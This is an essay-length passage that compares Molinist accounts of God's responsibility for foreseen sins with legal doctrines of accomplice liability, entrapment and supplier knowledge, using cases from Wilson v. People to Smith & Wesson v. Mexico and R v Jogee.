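The Coventry analogy also leaves out part of what God does. In the story, Churchill fails to stop bombers that someone else has built and sent. Molina's God creates the airmen, knowing that they will freely bomb the city if they exist and receive the order, and he puts them where they will receive it. A closer parallel would be a prime minister who guided the bombers to Coventry to protect a more important target. He might have a defence, but he would need a much better one than that he had allowed the bombing.

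### Sins that serve a plan

Keathley says that all Christians believe God works through the evil people do, and he cites three Bible passages. But "working through" a sin sounds like using it as a means, and his defence of God's intentions has to deny that God does this. Some of the passages are harder to reconcile with that defence than others.

Isaiah 10 describes the king of Assyria as the rod with which God punishes a disobedient people. God then punishes the king, who cared only about conquest. The case is close to Keathley's executioner. If the people deserved the punishment, God can want it without wanting the king's cruelty or pride.

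In Genesis, Joseph's brothers sell him to traders who take him to Egypt. He rises to power there and stores grain against a famine, saving many lives, including his brothers'. In chapter 50 he tells them that they meant evil against him but God meant it for good. A Molinist can say that God needed Joseph to be in Egypt but didn't need anyone to sell him, since Joseph might have gone there to trade.

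That may be true, but God chose this route knowing fully what it involved. Suppose a man wants his rival out of town for a week and lets slip to some kidnappers where the rival will be. He would have been just as pleased if the rival had gone on holiday, but he still used a kidnapping to get what he wanted. God would be easier to defend if every other way of getting Joseph to Egypt would have led to something worse. A Molinist can suppose this, because on the Molinist view God does not choose what people would freely do. But this defence depends on what the alternatives were, and the origin of the brothers' intentions adds little to it.

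In the third passage, Acts 2, Peter tells a crowd in Jerusalem that Jesus was given up to them by God's plan and foreknowledge, and that they crucified him. The comparison with an executioner does not help here, because the death sentence was itself unjust, and any attempt to separate the death from the injustice runs into the problem of closeness again.

Keathley denies that God creates the sinner *merely* so that he will sin, but very few human arrangers act merely so that someone will do wrong. Someone who hires a killer usually wants an inheritance or revenge, and the employer who leaves bait on a desk may want an excuse to dismiss a man she dislikes. Having a further purpose does not stop them from intending the wrong as a means to it. Anderson's seventh sense contains the same point, since he says Molinists hold that God ordains sin as a means to a greater good.

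Keathley's reply works better for sins that play no part in any plan. If God wants a world of free people and knows that one of them will steal a coat, the theft may be no use to him, and he could regret it and still have reason to make the world. Most of the wrongs that people foresee when they build roads, open shops or lend money likewise play no part in their plans. Welty has since replied to Keathley in "Molinist Gun Control", published in 2019 in a collection Welty helped to edit.

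### Is a free story worth its crimes?

McNabb instead concedes that Welty's argument is sound. He says that God does need to be the author of sin in the sense used by Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian who called God the "disposer and orderer of sin". But he argues that Molinists can give a better reason than Calvinists can why God would do this.

He starts from a proposal by Alvin Plantinga. The best possible worlds, Plantinga suggests, include God's becoming human and dying to save people from their sins. Worlds like that must contain sins to be saved from, so God has a reason to permit them. Philosophers call this the *felix culpa* theodicy, from a Latin phrase for a fortunate fault. McNabb adds that the story is only as good as it should be if the people in it are free. He compares two versions:

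- God determines that people go astray, dies for them, and then irresistibly draws some of them back.
- God lets people reject him, dies for them, and then invites them all back, and a great many freely return.

McNabb thinks the second is plainly the better love story. The first resembles a man who forces his lover to leave him and then makes it impossible for her not to return. McNabb makes the same point with two Mario games. In one the player cannot lose, and in the other he might never reach the end but wins through skill. The second is a better game, and only its player deserves praise for winning.

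Keathley uses freedom to argue that God does not intend the sin, whereas McNabb treats freedom as part of what makes the sin worth allowing. McNabb's defence is therefore about justification, and it can succeed only if the good is great enough and there is no better way of getting it. It also makes the problem with means worse, because if God wants a rescue, he needs people to be in danger. A fire chief who put matches where he knew an arsonist would find them, so that the town could see a heroic rescue, would not improve his case by pointing out that the arsonist was free.

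Another difficulty with the video game comparison is that nobody else suffers when the player loses, whereas Angie dies when Bullet Bill chooses badly. She may reasonably ask why the value of a story about his freedom should count against her life. Christians can answer that God will make it up to her in heaven, or that the rescue was for her too, but a human arranger can give a victim neither answer.

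Jerry Walls had already asked whether the God of the Molinists is good enough. In "Is Molinism as Bad as Calvinism?" (1990), he considered both God's goodness and human freedom as he compared Molinist and Calvinist views of providence and of how God decides who will be saved. Calvinists believe that God gives saving grace to some people and withholds it from others. A God with middle knowledge might do something similar by choosing whom to put in circumstances where they would accept grace.

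Walls later reviewed *Calvinism and the Problem of Evil*, the book that contains Welty's chapter, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He praised the chapter as an elegant case that Molinists face parallel problems about God's responsibility for sin, and did not try to refute it. He still found Calvinism worse, mainly because of hell. He asks why, if God can determine people's choices and leave them free in the sense that Calvinists accept, he does not determine everyone to choose well, so that nobody is damned.

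This gives free will a role in the arranger's defence that Welty's gun examples do not cover. Molina's God can change Judas's circumstances but not what Judas would freely do in them. He therefore cannot choose the option that would sacrifice least, the same world with a better choice in it, though a God who determines choices could. Someone who foresees a wrong may have fewer ways of avoiding it when he cannot control what the wrongdoer wants. This does little to help the shooter, because he could always put the gun down.

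### Complete control

Everything so far assumes that Bullet Bill is free. Dean Zimmerman, an American philosopher, challenged that assumption in 2009. He argued that Molinists must allow for a possible world in which God could get any person to do anything open to that person by choosing the right circumstances. Those circumstances need not seem relevant. God might settle what someone freely does billions of years later by arranging specks of dust before the Big Bang. Zimmerman finds it hard to believe that anyone so completely under another's control is free, though he admits he cannot prove it.

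If he is right, Molinists lose their reply about where the intention begins, because the living gun would differ from an ordinary gun only in its ammunition. The shooter would be the only free person involved, and God's position would be as bad as Craig says it is under Calvinism.

In *Modest Molinism*, Bergmann (2024) defends the Molinists against Zimmerman. He agrees with Thomas Flint, another Molinist, that Zimmerman has given no argument that this kind of control removes freedom. A person who acts freely could have refrained, and God would then have known something different, as Molina held of Judas.

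Bergmann also argues that total control is no worse for freedom than the ordinary cases Molinists already accept. His example is the man in Luke 19 who lets Jesus's disciples take his donkey when they tell him that the Lord needs it. Jesus seems to have known that those words would be enough. Zimmerman says that if this man is free, so is a person whom God could steer in everything, and Bergmann thinks both are free.

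Bergmann's most useful point about the arranger's blame concerns the word "manipulation". People usually use it for control that has a bad motive, harms the person controlled or fails to respect him. Bergmann does not think control is manipulative in this sense just because it relies on knowing what someone will freely do. Parents sometimes rightly steer their children, even grown ones, though they can go too far. God's relationship to people as their creator makes more control appropriate, and a perfectly good God would not abuse it. Bergmann adds that even a God without middle knowledge would know people's motives and weaknesses far better than any parent or con artist does, and would lovingly use that knowledge for their good.

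The man with the donkey is an easy case, because lending a donkey is a kindness. It is harder to say that God steers people for their good when they freely betray a friend or kill a stranger. Bergmann can say that everything will work out well in the end, but the argument then rests on that promise, as McNabb's does, and no longer on the person's freedom.

His test for bad manipulation also does little to excuse people who set up a wrong. A parent who leaves a teenage son alone with the car keys, expecting him to take the car without permission, may hope that a scare will teach him caution. She has a good motive and a parent's standing toward her son, but she also puts other drivers at risk, and she has no such standing toward them. A con artist who learns which appeals a lonely widower cannot resist, and makes them at the right moment, has neither the good motive nor the standing. The widower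 may hand over his savings freely, but nobody thinks this excuses the con artist.

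## Wilson v. People: helping a burglar in order to have him caught

Most people tried as accomplices wanted the crime to succeed. In 1938 a Colorado man named Wilson lifted a burglar through a shop window, telephoned the police while the burglar was still inside, and told them what he had done. A jury convicted him anyway. His appeal depended on his aim, which was also the main point in Keathley's defence of God.

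The Supreme Court of Colorado set out the facts in *Wilson v. People* (1939). Wilson worked for his father, a deputy district attorney. On 19 February he was in a café in Sterling when Dwight Pierce, a hotel janitor who had been drinking, came in and asked him to help find more liquor. Wilson fetched a bottle of sloe gin and they drank some of it. Then Wilson's wristwatch disappeared. He accused Pierce of taking it, and they argued so loudly that the staff asked them to leave.

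Pierce had begun to talk over the gin about burglaries he had committed, including one at the Wheat Growers Cafe a few days earlier. In the furnace room of his hotel, he wrote a list of tools for future jobs, and Wilson said he could get them. Wilson had the keys to his father's office and suggested going there to start on the jobs. At the office they had the idea of breaking into Hecker Brothers' Drugstore. Witnesses disagreed about who named the drugstore first, but the court accepted that the idea of burglary came from Pierce.

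At the shop, Wilson lifted Pierce up to break the glass above the front door, took the broken glass from him, and lifted him again to let him climb through. While Pierce was at the cash register, Wilson ran to his father's office and called the police. He then went back and took two or three bottles of liquor that Pierce handed out to him. When the police asked how he knew that Pierce was inside, he replied, "I boosted him in." Pierce escaped through the back door, and Wilson tracked him to his hotel room and identified him. Wilson told the police that he had wanted to get even over the watch, which he had no other hope of recovering. He later told them that he had wanted to catch Pierce in the act.

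Prosecutors charged Wilson with aiding burglary and larceny (theft). The trial judge told the jury that anyone who tries to detect other people's crimes must "himself stop short of lending assistance". Wilson had never denied lifting Pierce, so this instruction left him without a defence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury should have decided whether Wilson helped with criminal intent. The judges thought the evidence strong enough to put to a jury, and they ordered a new trial.

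### How complicity works

Wilson never entered the shop, but he was convicted of Pierce's offences. Girgis (2013) points out in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability* that an accomplice to murder in American law is convicted of murder and faces the same range of punishments as the killer. The accomplice's liability derives from the offence of the principal, the person who commits it, so Wilson could not have been Pierce's accomplice if Pierce had committed no offence.

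An accomplice must contribute something, but it can be very little, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the crime would have failed without it. Girgis cites a California case in which a man was liable for a robbery although he only stood a few feet away as a lookout, which is much less than Wilson did.

Since so little help is enough, guilt depends mostly on the helper's state of mind. He must intend to help, so a builder who forgets his ladder beside a shop is not an accomplice of the burglar who climbs it. He must also intend the offence. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether knowing that the offence will happen can be enough. The question matters most for people who sell things to criminals.

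The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, combines these requirements in section 2.06. Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability* reproduces its opening, which makes a person guilty of an offence committed "by the conduct of another person for which he is legally accountable". He is accountable as an accomplice if, "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense", he does one of three things:

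- He solicits the other person to commit it.
- He aids the other person in planning or committing it, or agrees or attempts to do so.
- He has a legal duty to prevent the offence and fails to make a proper effort.

New Jersey's legislature adopted the same list, which appears in the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023).

Wilson certainly intended to help Pierce through the window, but it is less clear whether he intended the burglary. Burglary is, roughly, breaking into a building in order to commit a crime there, so Pierce's burglary was complete once he was inside. Wilson wanted him to go in to steal, because otherwise there would have been nothing to catch him doing. In that sense Wilson intended a burglary, and on a literal reading of the Code he had the purpose of facilitating one.

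The Colorado court focused instead on whether Wilson himself had a thief's state of mind. Theft requires an intention that the owner lose the goods permanently. The court relied on an Idaho case, *State v. Bigley*, in which the defendant had wanted his companions to complete a bank burglary but did not intend the bank to lose its money permanently. The Idaho judges reversed his conviction. The Colorado court also quoted Wharton's criminal law treatise, which explains that a detective who joins thieves may provoke them to carry off the goods, but does not aim at the owner's ultimate loss. Even thoroughly unworthy motives do not make him a thief. Wilson's wish for revenge was therefore not enough to convict him, and the court suspected that the jury had given it too much weight.

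### Why a free choice needs its own doctrine

A simpler law might have punished Wilson for being one of the causes of the burglary. Hart and Honoré's theory rules this out, because Pierce's free and informed choice to break in counts as an intervening free act. The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish used the same idea in 1985 to explain why complicity exists. As Capps summarises his principle in a University of Chicago dissertation, someone who would be guilty only because his act led to a certain result has not committed the crime if it did so through another person's voluntary act. Under this principle, a person who hires a killer does not himself commit the murder, but he is guilty of it because the law of complicity makes him answerable for the killer's offence. Ordinary influence, such as making a friend greedy by boasting about money, does not make anyone answerable in this way.

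The principle does not apply when the person who performs the act makes no free and informed choice to commit an offence. Suppose Wilson had wanted the liquor for himself and told Pierce that the shop belonged to his father, who had lost the key. Pierce climbs in as a favour and hands out the bottles. Because Pierce believes he has permission, he commits no burglary, so Wilson cannot be his accomplice. Lawyers call Pierce an innocent agent and treat Wilson as the offender, much as if he had hooked the bottles out with a pole. The Code's wording, which New Jersey has enacted in *N.J. Stat. Ann. § 2C:2-6* (2026), covers anyone who "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act while having the state of mind the offence requires. "Irresponsible" extends the rule to people who cannot be guilty, such as young children.

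In Welty's terms, an innocent agent is like the ordinary bullet and Pierce is like Bullet Bill. The law puts someone who acts through an innocent agent in a different category from someone who acts through a person like Pierce, but a court can convict both of the same crime.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg doubted that free choices break causal chains at all. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that he thought the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less reason there is to say that it breaks the causal link between the earlier actor and the result, even if it is voluntary. He compared influence to pulling a trigger. If a slight pull sets someone off, his own character explains most of what he does, but if it takes a strong pull, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied the pressure.

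*Novus Actus and Beyond* uses Feinberg's idea to explain the English case of *Field*. A man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity, then encouraged him to drink himself to death. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that the victim's choice was uninformed because he knew he was drinking whisky but not why his companion was pouring it. The article finds this reasoning strained and considers it a more convincing explanation that the killer had worked for months to produce exactly this behaviour and intended the result.

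Pierce was already boasting of burglaries and needed little persuading, which suggests that the break-in was mostly his own doing. But the article adds that an arranger who knowingly exploits someone's inclinations cannot excuse himself by pointing out how easily they gave way. On this view Wilson did help to cause the burglary. *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, goes further and argues that accomplices generally cause the harms they aid, so the law does not need a separate doctrine for them. Dropping the doctrine would make little difference to Wilson, because a court that treated him as a cause of the burglary would still have to ask what he intended.

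### Wanting the crime but not the loss

Pierce burgled the shop, and he got in because Wilson lifted him. The owners were left with at least a broken window, and the court does not mention any sign that they had agreed to let anyone use their shop as a trap. Even so, there is a good argument for acquitting Wilson.

Girgis argues that complicity should depend on the helper's attitude to the criminal's plan. A getaway driver paid in advance may not care whether the burglary happens, but he wants the burglar to keep planning it, since otherwise nobody would need a getaway. Girgis would treat a helper as an accomplice if the helper intends another person to form or keep a plan to commit a crime, and neither expects nor intends that person to fail. In his example, Cassius wants the serial killer Brutus to set out to murder Caesar because he knows that guards will catch Brutus first. Cassius is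 not an accomplice to murder, because although he wants Brutus to have a murderous plan, he does not share Brutus's disregard for Caesar's life.

Wilson's case differs from Cassius's because he called the police too late to stop the burglary. He may have expected the theft to fail, since the police were coming, but he expected the break-in to succeed. Under a strict reading of Girgis's test, he would be guilty of burglary but not theft. That seems fair, because a break-in wrongs the owners even if they get everything back. To match Cassius, Wilson would have had to call before the break-in and have officers waiting at the door.

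The trial judge's stricter rule also has a practical advantage, because without it anyone caught helping a burglar can claim that he was only pretending. The Colorado court cited an Illinois case, *Price v. People*, in which the defendant went along on a robbery with an unloaded gun. Earlier that day he had told a constable when and where the robbery would happen and who would commit it, and the Illinois judges thought that no sane guilty man would have done that. Wilson told nobody until Pierce was inside. He might have joined in earnest and then betrayed Pierce out of anger over the watch, in which case he was a burglar when he lifted Pierce. His intention at that moment is what counts, so his later call could only be evidence of it. The Colorado court quoted a legal encyclopedia's rule that a pretended accomplice need not tell an officer beforehand, but one who has done so will be much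 easier to believe.

If Pierce had escaped with the contents of the cash register, Wilson's intention at the window would have been the same, so by the court's reasoning he would be no more guilty of theft. But the owners would have lost money through a scheme they knew nothing about, and they could reasonably expect Wilson to repay them, because he had no right to risk their property, however confident he was that Pierce would be caught.

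Wilson would have been in more danger of conviction if someone had been hurt. Many offences require only recklessness about whether someone gets hurt. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Title LXII*, an accomplice in the conduct that causes a result is guilty of the offence if he has the state of mind about that result that the offence requires. Suppose glass from the window had fallen and blinded a passer-by. Wilson had lifted Pierce up so that Pierce could break it. If Wilson had ignored an obvious risk to people below, his wish to see Pierce arrested would be no defence, because the prosecution would not need to show that he wanted anyone to lose anything. If Pierce had attacked a night watchman instead, it would be harder to convict Wilson of the assault, because he had helped only with the entry.

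Wilson's moral position is worse than his legal defence suggests. He was all but certain that Pierce would break in. He went beyond enabling the burglary and came close to procuring it by fetching the gin, promising tools and proposing to start on the jobs. The burglary was also his means of getting even, so he cannot call it a side effect. Liguori's fathers and masters tested members of their own households, but Wilson had no authority over Pierce and was using other people's property. It counts in his favour that Pierce seems to have been a practised burglar, whose arrest might have spared other shopkeepers. But Pierce had already confessed to the Wheat Growers Cafe burglary, and Wilson could have reported that without helping him commit another.

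### Why Pierce has no defence

Pierce might complain that Wilson had set him up. If a police officer had done the same, Pierce could at least have pleaded entrapment under American law, though his past burglaries would have counted against him. He could not plead it here because Wilson was a private person. In *U.S. v. Valencia* (1980), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated its earlier rulings that entrapment "must come from the government". In one of those rulings, the court explained that the government should not prosecute people it has urged to commit a crime. Colorado had not urged Pierce to do anything. If Wilson's father had sent him to the café on official business, Pierce would have had a better argument, but the court in *Wilson* mentions no such instruction.

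This leaves a puzzle about blame, because a person usually does not know that the stranger tempting him is a police officer, and he makes the same choice for the same reasons whoever the stranger is. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe (2005), in *The Government Beguiled Me*, calls this the problem of private entrapment. In 1864 a New York court rejected what Yaffe identifies as the first entrapment plea in the United States, observing that God did not excuse Eve on the ground that the serpent beguiled her. Yaffe asks why temptation by the government should make a difference when temptation by a private person does not. He does not think it enough to say that the government contradicts itself by tempting people and then punishing them, since urging someone to commit a crime is different from telling him it is legal.

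Yaffe's own explanation begins with the idea that people deserve punishment only if they brought it on themselves. He takes this to mean that the act's illegality should have counted in their thinking as a reason against it, and that they chose the act anyway. But a feature shared by all of someone's options gives him no reason to prefer one over another. If he will lose $100 whatever he does, he can ignore the loss when he decides. Yaffe calls this the canceling effect.

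Yaffe argues that officers who set out to make someone break the law produce this effect, at least in part. If the target refuses one offer, they make a better one, and if a legal way of accepting appears, they withdraw the offer. The target therefore cannot get what they are offering without committing a crime. A drug dealer, by contrast, wants his customer's money and would be just as happy to sell him something legal. Yaffe concludes that the dealer's customer deserves punishment but the officers' target might not.

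The difficulty is that the target can refuse every offer, and then he has broken no law. Yaffe answers by imagining officers with unlimited power and determination, who would eventually find an offer that the target accepted. Real officers give up, and Yaffe admits that their efforts only partly cancel the illegality and that he cannot say how much of it must be canceled to make punishment undeserved.

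Yaffe acknowledges that his theory does not depend on who employs the tempter. He imagines a child protection group that tempts people into buying child pornography so that they can be prosecuted. Yaffe thinks that someone the group pursues zealously enough is not culpable, even though the group is private. On the evening of the burglary, Wilson was a tempter of this kind. He wanted to catch Pierce committing a crime, so it would not have served his purpose if Pierce had entered a shop with the owner's permission.

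Pierce would probably still be guilty on Yaffe's theory, for another reason. Someone who was already considering such crimes had chances to treat their illegality as a reason against committing them before anyone tempted him. Pierce said he had burgled a café a few days before, and he was making a list of tools.

A janitor with no such history, whom Wilson had spent weeks persuading, would have a much stronger complaint. Yaffe's theory might excuse him, but the Second Circuit's rule would not. Glanville Williams would have treated the burglary as the janitor's own free act, though he accepted that a judge could consider such influences in sentencing.

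## Smith and Wesson v. Mexico: selling with knowledge of later crimes

Wilson wanted Pierce to break into the drugstore, but a shopkeeper who sells bolt cutters to a burglar usually doesn't want the burglary to happen. He may suspect what the cutters are for, but he would make the same profit if the buyer used them lawfully. The sale clearly helps the burglar, so whether the shopkeeper is an accomplice depends on whether knowing about the crime is enough or he must also intend it.

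The government of Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and one distributor over weapons that reached its drug cartels, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*. In 2005 Congress had passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, bars lawsuits against the gun trade over harm caused solely by criminal misuse of a gun. A suit may still go ahead if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and that violation was a close enough cause of the harm. Mexico argued that dealers broke such laws when they sold to traffickers, and that the manufacturers broke them too by aiding and abetting the dealers, so its claim for money depended on the rules of complicity.

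A federal appeals court let some of Mexico's claims proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2025. The justices asked whether the conduct Mexico plausibly alleged would amount to aiding and abetting. They did not weigh evidence because the suit ended before trial.

### What the gunmakers allegedly knew

Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints long extracts. Mexico made three main complaints:

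- The manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling illegally.
- They did not impose controls on their distributors and dealers that would have reduced illegal sales.
- They designed and marketed guns that cartels coveted, including military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names or images from Mexican history, and did not try to make serial numbers that criminals could not deface.

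Kagan found no aiding and abetting, though she had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. She also accepted that the manufacturers could do more to identify those dealers and cut off their supply.

Kagan's main objection to the first complaint was that Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico never claimed that the distributors lacked independence. Mexico did not name the dealers itself, and it acknowledged that government agencies only occasionally told the companies which dealers had sold guns later traced to crimes in Mexico. The manufacturers also sold to everyone on the same terms. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that merely continuing to supply known rogue dealers could ever be enough.

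Justice Kagan treated the missing controls as a failure to act, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the person has an independent duty to act. As for the designs, law-abiding customers bought the same guns in large numbers, and federal law did not require tamper-proof serial numbers.

This reasoning rests on a test that the American judge Learned Hand devised in 1938. An accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and try to make it succeed. A company that would sell just as many guns without the traffickers does not obviously wish to bring about their crimes.

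Molina would not have accepted equal treatment of all customers as an excuse, but Kagan used it more narrowly, as evidence that the companies had not taken the traffickers' side. It is good evidence of that, but it suggests only that the companies were indifferent.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result without addressing the moral question. She thought Congress had passed the statute so that legislatures, rather than courts, would decide what duties gunmakers have. She did not say whether the same business practices might count as aiding and abetting under some other law.

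### From knowing to joining in

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was passing it to addicts. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate received 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every *month*, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine. The company offered him special discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Three years earlier, in *United States v. Falcone*, the Court had cleared people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, because knowledge was not enough to convict them and the evidence about the size of the sales was too vague to prove more.

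A California appeal court tried to draw a rule from these two cases in 1967. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. A policewoman who signed up as a customer hinted broadly that she was a prostitute, and the office manager assured her the service was discreet. Lauria later admitted that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes. He knew one of them, Terry, was a prostitute because he had hired her himself, and he knew she paid for 500 calls a month. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told the police. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, and the trial court threw out the charge.

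The appeal court agreed with the trial court. Justice Fleming, in *People v. Lauria*, held that a supplier must both know of the illegal use and intend to further it, but that a court can sometimes infer the intention from the knowledge. He listed four situations:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The supplier has a stake in the crime | A landlord lets a room to a prostitute from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. at a grossly inflated rent |
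| The goods have no legitimate use | A wire service sells racing information that only illegal bookmakers need |
| The volume is far too large for lawful use, or illegal buyers make up much of the business | Dr Tate's morphine, or a directory made up almost entirely of prostitutes' advertisements |
| The crime is serious | Someone sells petrol knowing that the buyer will make firebombs with it |

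Lauria charged normal prices for a service with many lawful uses, and the prosecution offered no evidence that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes. Prostitution was also only a misdemeanour, and Fleming refused to infer intention from knowledge alone for such minor offences. He left the question open for some felonies (more serious crimes) that are wrong mainly because the law forbids them.

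Unlike the other three facts in the table, the seriousness of the crime is not evidence that the seller intends it. An inflated rent suggests that the landlord profits from prostitution and wants it to continue. The petrol seller may have no more interest in the fire than Lauria had in Terry's appointments, and the danger that people will burn to death does not make him any likelier to want that. Fleming explained the relevance of seriousness by saying that people have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from felonies than from petty offences. That is a sensible view, but it makes the petrol seller guilty for ignoring a duty, and Fleming obscures this by writing of inferring his intention.

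*Rosemond v. United States* (Kagan 2014) also seems at first to make knowledge enough for aiding a crime. Justus Rosemond went with two others to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyers punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and either Rosemond or one of his companions got out of the car and fired at them. Federal law adds a long sentence for using a gun in a drug deal. Prosecutors argued that even if the companion fired, Rosemond had aided the gun offence by taking part in the deal.

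The Court held that Rosemond intended an armed drug deal if he knew beforehand that a companion would be armed and took part anyway, whether "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". He did not have to help with the gun itself or want one there. But he had to know about it early enough to act on that knowledge, most obviously by walking away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court set aside the judgment against him.

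Kagan's two opinions fit together better than they seem to. Rosemond had already joined a crime, and his knowledge determined how large that crime was. The gunmakers were running a lawful business, so Mexico had to rely on their knowledge to show that they had joined a crime at all. The point about timing applies to sellers too, since a shopkeeper who learns of the burglary after the customer has left with the bolt cutters did not choose to help with it.

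### Knowing which customers

Mexico lost partly because it could not show that the gunmakers knew who the rogue dealers were. Two cases about internet companies show how much that knowledge would have helped Mexico's case.

In 2017 an Islamic State (ISIS) gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. According to the US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that their recommendation algorithms had helped. The family did not need to show that the companies wanted an attack, because the antiterrorism statute covers anyone who aids and abets "by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

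The family lost anyway. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the algorithms were part of the general infrastructure because they matched any content with any user likely to view it. *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his statement that the algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content". The companies had given ISIS no special treatment and, by the family's own account, had mostly stood back and watched.

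This resembles Molina's argument that God's concurrence is indifferent between good and evil acts, and it has the same weakness. An algorithm can be indifferent to what a video contains and still pick out the people most likely to watch a recruitment film, which is more than a swordmaker does when he serves whoever walks in. But the algorithm predicted only that someone would watch a video, not that he would attack a nightclub. Thomas also limited his conclusion to the algorithms "as presented here", so the case does not settle what would follow if a company's system predicted the violence.

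*Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned more specific knowledge of customers' wrongdoing. Cox sells internet access. Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices of illegal copying. They argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new assessment of damages but left Cox liable for contributing to its customers' copying.

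The Supreme Court reversed that too. It held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner must show that the provider either actively encouraged the copying or sold a service tailored to it. Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep liability for people who materially contribute to infringement, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). For decades, lower courts had accepted liability based on knowledge, according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

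So Cox won even though, according to the music companies, it knew that particular customers kept breaking the law. The ruling interprets copyright law and does not bind a criminal court trying a gun seller. But it suggests that Mexico might have lost even if it had named the dealers, because the Court now wants proof that the supplier intended to help the offender.

### England's wrong turn

For about thirty years English judges gave foresight more weight than this. In 1984 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, decided the Hong Kong case of *Chan Wing-Siu*. Under its rule, if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit another, the other was guilty of the further crime if he had foreseen that it might happen, even if he had not intended it. The House of Lords later endorsed the rule, so a burglar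 who realised that his partner might kill someone could be guilty of murder if the partner did.

Ameen Jogee and his friend Mohammed Hirsi spent an evening in June 2011 drinking and taking drugs. In the early hours they went back to a woman's house in Leicester, where Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed a man named Fyfe to death. Jogee was at the front door, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi while realising that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm, and the jury convicted him.

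Hughes and Toulson (2016) held in *R v Jogee* that earlier courts had been wrong to treat foresight of a crime as if it were the intention to help with it. If someone carries on with one crime while foreseeing that a companion may commit another, that is evidence, sometimes powerful, that he intends to help with both. The earlier approach produced an odd result, because the person who did the stabbing was a murderer only if he intended to kill or cause serious harm, while his companion needed only to foresee that he might. The judges thought Jogee was guilty of at least manslaughter, and asked the lawyers whether he should be retried for murder.

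The ruling did not free people convicted under the old rule. Counsel (2016), a magazine for barristers, put the number convicted of murder as secondary parties between 2005 and 2013 at almost 500. Anyone whose time to appeal had run out needed special permission, which the Court of Appeal would grant only if he showed "substantial injustice". Showing that the judge had misstated the law was not enough. Hughes and Toulson reasoned that the mistake would not always have mattered, since a jury that was sure of foresight might also have inferred intention. That is often plausible, but a prisoner then has to argue about how a jury would have answered a question it was never asked.

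*Jogee* is stricter towards suppliers than Learned Hand's formula, which requires an accomplice to wish for the crime. Hughes and Toulson distinguish intending to help from wanting the crime. In their example, a man gives a weapon to someone he knows has no lawful purpose for it, meaning to provide the means for a crime but not caring whether the other person ever uses it. He is an accomplice if the crime happens, though he would not be under Hand's formula. The example would still not cover the American gunmakers, because it depends on knowing that a particular recipient has no lawful use for the weapon.

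### Should knowing help be enough?

The alternative is to hold people liable when they knowingly give substantial help, whatever their purpose. The text of the antiterrorism statute in *Taamneh* already does this, and England has gone further. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something that could help a crime, if he believes that the crime will happen and that his act will help it. He has a defence if he acted reasonably in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

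The main argument for such a rule is that the seller's indifference leaves the victim no better off. If a customer tells a shopkeeper that he is buying a knife to kill his wife, the shopkeeper can save her by refusing, and he loses only one sale. It would be strange to excuse him because he would have been just as happy to sell the knife to a cook. Fleming's petrol seller shows that judges give this argument weight even when their official test is intention. So does *R v Bainbridge*, an English case Fleming cites, in which a man was guilty as an accessory because he supplied cutting equipment to someone he knew meant to break into a bank.

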